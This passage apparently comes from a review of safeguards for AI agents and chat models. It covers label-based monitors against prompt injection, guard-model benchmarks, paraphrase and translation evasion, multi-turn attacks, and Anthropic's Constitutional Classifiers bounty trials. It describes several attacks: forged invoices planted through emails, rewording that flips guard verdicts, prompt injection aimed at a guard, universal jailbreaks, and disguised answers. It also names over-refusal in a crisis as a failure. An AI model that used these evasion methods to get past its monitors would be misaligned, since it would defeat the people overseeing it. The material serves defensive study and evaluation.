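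Now suppose the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and the account number appears only in the email. If the rule requires a trusted account number, the monitor blocks the thief's forged invoice, but it also blocks a genuine one, because both account numbers came from an untrusted email.

The labels still apply when outputs return as inputs. When a tool stores data, Costa and colleagues' method gives the stored copy the combined label of the request and everything that went into it. If the assistant saves the thief's account number in a note, the number is still labeled untrusted when the assistant rereads the note a month later, even if the model has reworded everything around it.

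### What the proofs cover

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data cannot pass directly into places an adversary can see. Indirect signals can still reveal information. For example, if the assistant pays Dana only when a confidential message mentions a merger, anyone who sees the payment learns about the merger. To prevent this, the system would have to block almost every publicly visible action after reading anything confidential. The proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the length of network packets.

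The guarantees assume that the user, the planning model, the system's instructions and the tools are trustworthy, and that the labels are correct. They also assume that the attacker can change only the data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. They do not protect against the model's own mistakes. If the model misreads the user's request and pays £400, the request is still trusted and the monitor allows the payment. FIDES also does not treat replies to the user as consequential, so a misleading summary could persuade the user to order a payment, and that order would be trusted.

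### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the planner, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. A defence that has a model remove unneeded tools before the task begins reduced this to 20. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on.

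The ordinary agent also allowed no attacks once it had labels and policy checks, so hiding the email in a variable mainly helps the agent get more work done safely. The absence of successful attacks also depended on favourable conditions. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it, whereas an operator labelling real data doesn't have a list of future attacks.

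The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

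FIDES recovered some of the lost tasks, but its completion rate was still 34 percentage points below the unprotected agent's on average. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o, which confused variable names and sometimes read untrusted data it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, made fewer of these mistakes, and with it FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Costa and colleagues also switched off the policy checks to isolate the effect of hiding data. The loss was then 23.7 points with GPT-4o and 6.3 with o1. Both models are now old, so the loss may be smaller with current ones.

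A better model can't remove the rest of the loss so easily. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. Many banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. A rule that blocks the attack also blocks the legitimate task unless someone vouches for the file.

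*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, CaMeL is much more secure than defenses that remove unneeded tools, mark untrusted text or repeat the user's instructions after it, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. The paper also considers attacks that cross from one agent to another, such as an injection that starts in a database. Labels can help in such a system only if agents send them along with their messages. If the first agent sends its output without the label, the second has no record that the text came from an attacker.

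### Fewer approvals instead of fewer tasks

Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to labels, because a task counts as failed if the protected agent would need a person's permission, while the unprotected agent may act without it. Many agents already ask before they act. GitHub Copilot, for example, can read files on its own in a common code editor but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the approvals an agent needs. On AgentDojo, basic labels reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

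Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the planning model the labels and rules, so that the model can avoid reading untrusted data unnecessarily. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

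On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and it reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, another security benchmark, but none of its tasks depend on what the agent reads. Kolluri and colleagues measured all of this without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every flagged call in a successful task.

Endorsement makes security depend partly on the user's judgement. If a user endorses the forged invoice without noticing the wrong account number, that number becomes trusted and the monitor will allow the payment. Asking for approval less often may still be safer, because people who see constant requests tend to stop reading them. The measurements cover only how often the agent asks, so they don't show whether people decide more carefully when asked less.

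### What the rules must get right

An exact monitor enforces only the rules it has, so its protection depends on the people who decide, for each tool, whether its actions are consequential and which arguments must come from a trusted source. Costa and colleagues say their test policies did not check tool arguments. Under such a policy, the assistant could pay the forged invoice, because the decision to pay came from the user and only the account number came from the thief. A rule for real payments would have to check the account number too.

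Someone also has to label the data. Costa and colleagues inferred who may read an email from its sender and recipients, though they acknowledge that people may have shared it more widely. They mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted if a classifier finds no prompt injection in it. This would allow some legitimate tasks that would otherwise be blocked, but any attack the classifier missed would also be labeled trusted. The monitor would still apply its rule exactly, but the system would be only as reliable as the classifier.

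Permitted actions can also do harm. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected the apparent successes across all their agents and excluded three kinds: actions that the monitor had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed some text without affecting the agent's plan. The policy allowed Slack messages without web links even from an untrusted context, as long as they revealed nothing confidential. An attacker might use such a message to mislead a colleague. Their count of zero successful attacks therefore means that no attack broke the rules, though an attack could still have done harm within them.

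All of these guarantees also depend on the monitor observing every relevant action. Schneider pointed out that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way the system can send one. He added that the program must not be able to alter the monitor. For an agent with labels, this means it must not be able to rewrite the labels either. Yang similarly assumes that the harness presents each tool call to AgentTrust before running it. Theorem 2 does not cover actions that the monitor never observes, so an operator has to inspect and test the system to establish that every consequential action reaches the check.

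## Tests on fixed datasets: accuracy, rewording and context

A monitor can check the recipient of a payment against an exact rule, but a guard that judges what a text means has to generalise from examples. Developers usually measure how well it generalises on a benchmark, a fixed collection of texts, each labelled with the correct verdict. Benchmarks make guards easy to compare, but a guard's score depends heavily on which texts the benchmark contains and how they are worded.

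### How developers train and score a guard

Developers usually build a guard model by training an existing language model on examples that pair a request or a response with the right verdict. For each example, the guard gives every possible verdict a probability, and the training algorithm adjusts the guard's parameters to raise the probability of the right one. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their guard, RealGuard, on 127,544 examples. For each exchange, RealGuard gives separate verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the model refused it, and whether the response is harmful.

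Researchers often summarise a guard's performance as an F1 score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, 400 of them harmful, and a guard produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Harmless prompts | 60 | 540 | 600 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 320 out of 380, or 84.2%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, here 320 out of 400, or 80%. F1 is their harmonic mean:

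F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 320 / (2 × 320 + 60 + 80) = 82.1%

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A guard with perfect precision that caught only 10% of harmful prompts would have an F1 of about 18%, although the ordinary average would be 55%.

The 540 harmless prompts that the guard correctly passed do not appear in the formula, so F1 depends on the mix of prompts. If the benchmark had 6,000 harmless prompts instead of 600 and the guard still flagged a tenth of them, its F1 would fall to 48.5%. A useless guard can also get a respectable score. On a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful, flagging every prompt gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%.

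### What the comparisons show

Liu and colleagues compared RealGuard with other guards on 13,474 examples from public benchmarks. They averaged each guard's F1 across the benchmarks, giving larger benchmarks more weight. In the table, 8B means about 8 billion parameters, and the time is how long the guard took per verdict when processing inputs in batches of eight.

| Guard | F1 on requests | F1 on responses | Time per verdict |
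|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 65.5 | 64.4 | 62 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict labels | 76.5 | 81.3 | 64 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose labels | 83.7 | 79.1 | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.0 | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| RealGuard 1B | 79.3 | 79.8 | 27 ms |
| RealGuard 8B | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 ms |

GuardReasoner is slow because it writes an explanation, averaging about 269 tokens, before each verdict. RealGuard starts from a trained GuardReasoner. Further training replaces the written explanation, one verdict at a time, with a few steps in which the guard feeds its internal state back to itself. The 8B version averages fewer than two such steps. If an operator wants an explanation, a separate small model can write one in about a quarter of a second, though Liu and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong verdict.

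The shorter delay matters most for agents. Over 200 checks in a row, an agent would wait a total of 158 seconds for GuardReasoner, 11 seconds for RealGuard 8B and 6 seconds for Llama Guard 3.

This way of reasoning explains little of RealGuard 8B's 14-point lead over Llama Guard 3 on requests. Liu and colleagues also trained a version from the same starting point on verdicts alone, and it scored 81.6 on requests and 79.9 on responses. Training on data similar to the benchmarks may explain part of the lead. RealGuard's training data came from four collections, WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, whose test portions supply about 59% of the examples in the comparison. The test examples are separate from the training examples, but the same people wrote or labelled both under the same policy, so an operator with a different policy shouldn't expect the same lead.

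Qwen3Guard's two rows show how much the policy affects the scores. Both rows use the same guard outputs and differ only in the rule that converts the guard's labels into "harmful" or "harmless". The looser rule raises F1 by 7 points on requests and lowers it by 2 on responses. Several of the gaps between leading guards are smaller than that.

An average can also hide large differences between benchmarks. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tested four guards, identified only by letter, on eight collections of prompts. Guard A scored 98.3 on SimpleSafetyTests and 52.9 on ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations with a chatbot. It beat Guard C by 19 points on HarmBench but trailed it by 31 on WildJailbreak, which consists of jailbreaks and similar prompts. An operator choosing between these two guards would need to know which collection is more like the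 service's own traffic.

### Why a new wording can change the verdict

A guard learns which texts to flag from training examples. If most of the harmful examples share certain words or a certain tone, the guard can classify them correctly by relying on those cues. It may then miss a harmful text that is reworded without them. If the new wording is very unlike the training data, the guard's verdict may be little better than a guess, because it was trained on no similar examples.

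The main model has usually learned from far more text than the guard and can understand wordings that the guard can't, including rare dialects and indirect descriptions. It then answers a request whose meaning the guard has missed. Ball and colleagues' proof covers an extreme case of this gap, in which only the main model has time to solve a puzzle, but ordinary language can produce the gap too.

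Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how rewording affected six guards. They had a language model respond to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and then paraphrase each response. The same model removed paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning. The guards scored every version from 0 to 1. In this study, a score near 1 means the guard considers the text safe, and a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe.

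A verdict "flips" if at least one paraphrase of a response scores on the other side of 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos calculated flip rates separately for responses the guard confidently called unsafe (a score of 0.25 or below), responses it confidently called safe (0.75 or above) and those in between. Depending on the guard, between 36% and 75% of the confidently unsafe responses had a paraphrase that the same guard called safe. The flip rate for confidently safe responses was below 1% for all six guards. Ordinary rewording therefore produced misses far more often than false alarms.

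These rates overstate how often a single rewording would get through. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 7% chance of passing, at least one would pass for about 52% of responses. The 52% figure applies to an attacker who can try many wordings and needs only one to pass, while 7% is closer to what happens when ordinary users vary their phrasing. Some of the rates are exactly 50%, 60% or 75%, which suggests that few responses were in the confidently unsafe group and that differences between individual guards are uncertain.

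Some flips may also have been correct. In one pair that Pinneri and Louizos give as an example, the original is an instruction not to let anyone in, and the paraphrase is an instruction to prevent unauthorised access. The paraphrase is a normal security instruction with a different meaning, so a guard could reasonably treat the two differently. Pinneri and Louizos tested their filtering model on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their standard, but this rose above 90% when they kept just its most confident decisions.

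Even so, the filter probably doesn't explain all the flips. In another example, a guard gave one polite refusal a score of 0.98 and another 0.41. The second mentioned "unsafe conversations", and the guard may have reacted to the word "unsafe".

### Training for consistency

One remedy is to add paraphrases to the training data. Any faithful paraphrase of a response labelled harmful is harmful too, so a developer can add many wordings without paying for more labels.

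Pinneri and Louizos used a method that needs no labels at all. Their training algorithm takes the guard's scores for all versions of a response, chooses a common target and penalises the guard for the distance between each score and the target. If the scores are p₁ to pₙ and the target is t, the penalty, called a consistency loss, is

(|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

The target score used in training determines what the guard learns. Suppose a harmful response and its paraphrases receive safety scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98. Their mean is 0.51, so a guard trained towards the mean would learn to pass all five. Pinneri and Louizos's method instead checks whether a few scores lie far from the rest. When these outliers are high, as they are here, it uses a lower target, such as the 25th percentile (0.20), and the guard learns to block all five. In their experiments, targets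 based on the mean pushed scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell.

The table shows results for the method with the adjusted target. The average flip rate weights the three confidence groups equally, though they contain different numbers of responses. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on BeaverTails, a human-labelled benchmark.

| Guard | Average flip rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
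|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

After training, all six guards were more consistent and five were slightly more accurate. But ShieldGemma 2B, which then had the lowest flip rate, was right on less than half of the benchmark. A method that trains a guard only on its own scores cannot correct a verdict that is wrong for every wording.

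Pinneri and Louizos then tested styles not included in the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Flips from confidently unsafe to safe fell for every guard, in one case from 85% to 27%. Flips from confidently safe to unsafe fell for three guards and rose for the other three. For Granite Guardian 8B they rose from 19% to 27%, so the training reduced its misses on unfamiliar styles partly in exchange for more false alarms.

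They also report that temperature scaling, which makes a guard's scores more or less extreme, cut ShieldGemma's flip rate for in-between responses from 50% to 3%. As they explain, temperature scaling cannot change any verdict, because it leaves the boundary at 0.5. The flip rate fell only because scaling changed which responses count as in between.

A probe offers a different remedy by using the main model's own processing of the prompt. Mohammad and Bayazıt's probe, HERALD, compares a prompt's internal representation at each layer with a direction learned from harmful examples. For harmful prompts the match tends to grow steadily from layer to layer, while for harmless ones it stays flat or fluctuates. Mohammad and Bayazıt claim a lead with every model they tested, but HERALD's advantage on WildJailbreak evidently depends on the model. In their own results, it scored 98.4 with OLMo2-7B,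 ahead of the best guard's 96.9, but 92.1 to 95.8 with the other three models, behind the two best guards.

### Translation and added documents

Translation can change all of a text's wording without changing its meaning. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares how often language models refuse unsafe prompts in ten African languages and in English translation. The models refused the English versions more often, although in some cases Amharic and Swahili had higher refusal rates than the other African languages. These results concern the models' own training, and a guard's verdicts could follow a different pattern. But because models may refuse less often in some languages, an operator who relies on a guard to make up for weak refusals should test the guard in every language its users speak.

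In this experiment, a second model classified each reply as a refusal or not. A detector built for the study found more refusals in the African languages than the baseline detector did. *AfriGuard* suggests this is partly because the new detector could process longer texts without truncating them. Some of the apparent difference between languages may therefore have come from the detector.

An assistant that retrieves documents before it answers normally has long inputs. If the guard also receives those documents, its input changes even when the request and the response stay the same. A harmless news report about a crime can add words that appeared mostly in harmful training examples, which could cause a false alarm. A guard trained on short exchanges may also give too little weight to one harmful sentence in twenty pages of harmless text. If the input exceeds the guard's maximum length, the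 software may cut off the harmful sentence.

A tester can measure this much as they would measure the effect of rewording, by running each exchange through the guard with and without unrelated, harmless documents and counting the verdicts that change. The documents must be irrelevant because context sometimes should change the verdict, as with the Slack credential in Microsoft's example. Scores on short exchanges don't measure whether a guard ignores irrelevant documents or takes relevant ones into account, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested RealGuard on extended dialogues.

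### Fewer false alarms from judging the response

A guard that judges the response as well as the request depends less on the user's phrasing, because a plainly written harmful answer contains the harm however the request was worded. This does not help if the user gets the model to answer in code, and rewording the response can also reverse the verdict, as it did in Pinneri and Louizos's experiment. But judging the response removes a common source of false alarms, because a model may answer an alarming request with a refusal or a warning that nobody needs to block.

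*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) introduces OutGuard, a guard built on this principle for models that accept images as well as text. OutGuard is a set of probes that read the main model's internal states at the response tokens. Each probe gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the verdict, because a harmful answer usually contains many harmless words. Li and Zhan trained one probe per layer, kept those that did well on validation data, and combined their verdicts by vote. A harmful request counts as a case to block only if the model gives a harmful answer.

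They tested OutGuard on two open models, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5:

| Test data | Misses, LLaVA | False alarms, LLaVA | Misses, Qwen | False alarms, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 5.5% | 7.5% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Other sources | 2.1% | 20.8% | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful | – | 58.4% | – | 63.2% |

On the first set, the four existing guards that Li and Zhan compared had false-alarm rates between 62% and 100%. One of them, QGuard, blocked everything. Its F1 on LLaVA was still 66.7%, the score a guard gets by flagging everything when half the examples are harmful. That was higher than the F1 of ProGuard, which did let some harmless responses through.

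Much of OutGuard's advantage comes from the definition of a false alarm. Li and Zhan count it as a false alarm when a guard blocks a dangerous request that the model would have refused anyway, although guards that judge requests are designed to block such requests. When they retrained LoD, another of the four, with the same labels as OutGuard, its false alarms on LLaVA fell from 63% to 11%, while its misses rose from 0.3% to 9.5%. OutGuard still had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the retrained LoD, but the change of labels accounts for most of the difference in false alarms between OutGuard and the original LoD.

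The last row of the table uses harmless prompts from XSTest that were written to resemble dangerous requests. OutGuard blocked more than half of these, while the other guards blocked between 71% and 100%. Its false-alarm rate also roughly tripled or quadrupled on data from other sources. Even at the lowest rate, 6.3%, OutGuard would block 63,000 of every million harmless exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues' safeguard flagged about 500 per million in production, though on very different traffic. A general-purpose assistant could hardly use OutGuard to block responses automatically at these rates.

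### What fixed tests leave out

Most of these benchmarks present one request, or one request and its response, but real users can spread a request over several messages. The central warning of Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) is that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic considers single prompts insufficient because people extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Anthropic's example, according to Business Standard, is a romance scam that the user presents as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a partner. Each question can look harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people.

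Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and reply to the tested model, then failing the tested model if any of its answers is inappropriate. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a test of this kind for AI companions, with 1,300 dialogues generated separately at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from Cisco, compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. Across 15 models from five companies, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 2% to 65% with one message and from 8% to 88% with several, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The ranking of the models also changed, so a buyer who relied on single-message scores to find the safest model could have chosen the wrong one.

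Longer conversations can have higher failure rates even if gradual escalation has no effect, because the model has more chances to fail. If a model had a constant 2% chance of failing at each turn, it would fail at least once in 9.6% of five-turn conversations and 13.2% of seven-turn ones. To isolate the effect of escalation, a tester would have to compare each conversation with as many separate attempts as it has turns. The total failure rate still matters to an operator, because users get several turns. These experiments tested models rather than guards, and a guard might do better or worse depending on how much of the conversation it receives.

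Refusal rates can also mislead. A model that declines every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person who needed support. Ryan quotes Anthropic's view that in a crisis "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* tells researchers to count excessive refusal as a failure alongside harm. A guard that replaces a supportive answer with a standard refusal fails in the same way, but its developers would record a correct flag if they had labelled the whole topic as harmful.

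The labels that a benchmark treats as correct can also be wrong. Li and Zhan used a vote of five language models to label responses as harmful or safe. Business Standard, reporting on Anthropic's paper, says that such a judge may rate a response as safe because it contains a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. OutGuard's training treats responses that lecture the user about law or ethics as safe. If the five models mislabeled responses with warnings in this way, OutGuard would learn the error from them, and a test labeled by the same models wouldn't reveal it. Anthropic recommends checking automated judges against human experts.

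A model or guard may also have seen the test questions during training. This is especially likely with public benchmarks, because training text collected from the internet may include them. New test data reduces the risk but makes scores from different years harder to compare directly.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure evaluation results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel of Stanford University added that each step from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation. A guard on a loop is part of such a system. When it blocks a passage, the main model continues from different text, so the guard next receives input that no fixed dataset contains.

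A fixed dataset also can't include attacks that someone designs after studying the guard. Li and Zhan tested OutGuard on three published kinds of jailbreak and found miss rates between 0% and 3.5%. All three are older than OutGuard, so nobody designed them to defeat it. An attacker who can see which attempts OutGuard blocks and adjust the next one might succeed far more often.

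## Paid attempts to defeat a guard: two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

A developer can test a guard against attackers who adapt by running a bounty programme. It gives outsiders access to a guarded model, sets questions that the guard should block, and pays people who get answers. Anthropic has run several such programmes on Constitutional Classifiers, the guards it built to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

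### The 2025 system

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects written in ordinary English. One list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. They used a language model without refusal training to write requests and answers based on the rules, then translated, paraphrased and disguised them to train the guards on many versions. A developer can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data. An input guard checked the prompt, and a separate output guard scored the answer after every token and could stop it partway.

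Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total, and they could earn up to $15,000 for a report. The task was to find one jailbreak that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. One report seemed to succeed only because a software fault released up to 128 more tokens after the guard had correctly flagged the answer.

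The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unfit for use. Sharma and colleagues report that a later version, which covered chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That result comes from an automated test of the later version. The bounty hunters never attacked that version, so their thousands of hours of effort tested a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. Anthropic also acknowledges that a bounty programme against the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

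The output guard never received the prompt, which left gaps because the meaning of an answer can depend on its prompt. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government testers found another weakness in early versions. A guard that is a language model can be vulnerable to prompt injection, so an attacker could change its verdict with text aimed at the guard. Anthropic patched this weakness. The testers also developed a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic responded by changing the design instead of just blocking that attack.

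### Judging an answer together with its prompt

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two guards with one exchange classifier, which judges the prompt alone before the model starts writing, then judges it together with the answer so far as each new batch of text arrives. Software can store the computation already done on earlier text, so the repeated checks don't have to redo it. The exchange classifier needed no special training because the existing input guard worked well when it also received the answer.

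The new guard cost 50% more to run than the older pair. The model checking the answers was now the size of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, whereas an even smaller one had checked them before.

Attackers can still try to disguise an answer, but the disguise can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older guards affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between the attacks is concerning because it suggests that someone could find a third that reduces the model's ability even less.

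### A cheap guard in front of an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a large one, which decides whether to refuse. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check.

The small classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the large one, and it escalates about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is

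1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The cascade uses less than half the compute of running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute (0.333 / 0.433). Escalating less often could save little more, because a system that never escalated would still use 0.333. Any large further saving therefore had to come from a first check that used less compute.

The exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole system. A newer large classifier and more efficient software account for a factor of 3, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade. The simple calculation above gives 2.3, so it slightly overstates the cascade's saving.

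A cascade can also miss more attacks, because the large classifier never receives an exchange that the small one passes. If the small classifier flagged 98% of attacks and the large one caught 95% of those, the system would catch 93.1%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their earlier tests, though a new kind of attack might not resemble them.

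### A probe inside the model

The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results:

zₜ = v · aₜ + b

Here aₜ contains the activations from all layers at token t, v contains the learned weights, and b is a constant. The result zₜ is a logit, a score that the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm.

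The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma 3 models as an example. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate guard would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Single tokens can produce misleading scores, so the training averages each logit with the 15 before it:

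z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one of 16 tokens scores 8 and the rest score −2, the average is −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm. Without averaging, that one token would have given a probability above 99.9% and stopped the answer. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

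Training is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must classify the answer while it is still being generated. A harmful answer and a harmless one can open with the same sentences. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm:

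wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

loss = Σₜ wₜ × ℓₜ

The sum over s covers all scored tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The penalty ℓₜ is −log σ(z̄ₜ) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − σ(z̄ₜ)) if it is harmless. The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are, and τ = 1 in the experiments.

Suppose an exchange has just four scored tokens, with smoothed logits of −4, −4, −4 and 3. The last token gets 99.7% of the weight, and the losses are:

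| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the weights above |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe receives almost no penalty for rating the opening as harmless, because it detected the harm when it appeared. The penalty for the one confident mistake in a harmless exchange is about four times as large as it would be with equal weights. This suits a guard that runs while the model is writing, since a single flag is enough to end the answer.

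The probe did well on about 7,000 exchanges recorded in earlier red-teaming, though nobody had designed those attacks to defeat a probe. With all three classifiers' thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, roughly 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the small classifier and almost as few as against the large one. The probe did worse without the averaging or the weighting, and worse again without both. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

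OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar change to the safeguards for GPT-5.6, which added classifiers that read activations. Adding such a probe requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model over the internet has to rely on its provider to do it.

### Why unlike guards combine well

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the large classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

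final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the answer would continue, because the classifier's negative score, which indicates a harmless exchange, narrowly outweighs the probe's positive score.

A combination like this works best when the two guards make different mistakes. Suppose each guard's scores for harmful exchanges follow a bell curve whose mean lies two standard deviations above the threshold. Each guard alone then misses 2.3% of them. If ρ is the correlation between their scores, the average of the two has a variance (1 + ρ)/2 times that of one guard. As the correlation falls, fewer averages end up below the threshold:

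| Correlation between the guards' scores | Share of harmful exchanges missed by their average |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The second guard adds nothing at a correlation of 1, because it always repeats the first one's errors. At a correlation of 0, when one guard gives a low score, the other usually gives an adequate one.

As expected, Cunningham and colleagues found that on their recorded attacks, the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the large classifier's scores than the small classifier's scores did, and that the probe and large classifier together let through the fewest attacks. The correlation is indirect evidence, because two guards can also give similar scores when both are right. The comparison also slightly favours the combinations, because each pair's weights came from the same test data used to measure the results. This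 bias is probably small for the probe and large classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well.

Anthropic also argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations much harder to manipulate than its final output. That is plausible, but none of the published trials tested it by having attackers try to defeat the probe alone.

The combination protects only the exchanges that the probe escalates. An attack with a low probe score never reaches the large classifier, even if that classifier would easily have recognised the harm. In a month of production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those escalated. Because the probe escalates many more exchanges than the system flags, it can underestimate some attacks and still escalate them.

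### How often the attacks worked

For all four systems, bounty hunters had to find one method that would extract answers to eight forbidden questions. Language models compared each answer with a list of details that an unguarded model would typically provide. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. Cunningham and colleagues call a vulnerability "high-risk" if the attack produced passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. The highest reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across trials.

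The trials focus on attacks that work across many questions because building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't easily tell which answers are wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who needs detailed answers at ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting one at each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, so it may understate the attacker's chances, since a jailbreak that works on one question may well work on the next. An attacker can also try again after a failure.

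The table gives the results per million queries, with 95% Poisson intervals, which are a standard way to express uncertainty about the rate of rare events.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
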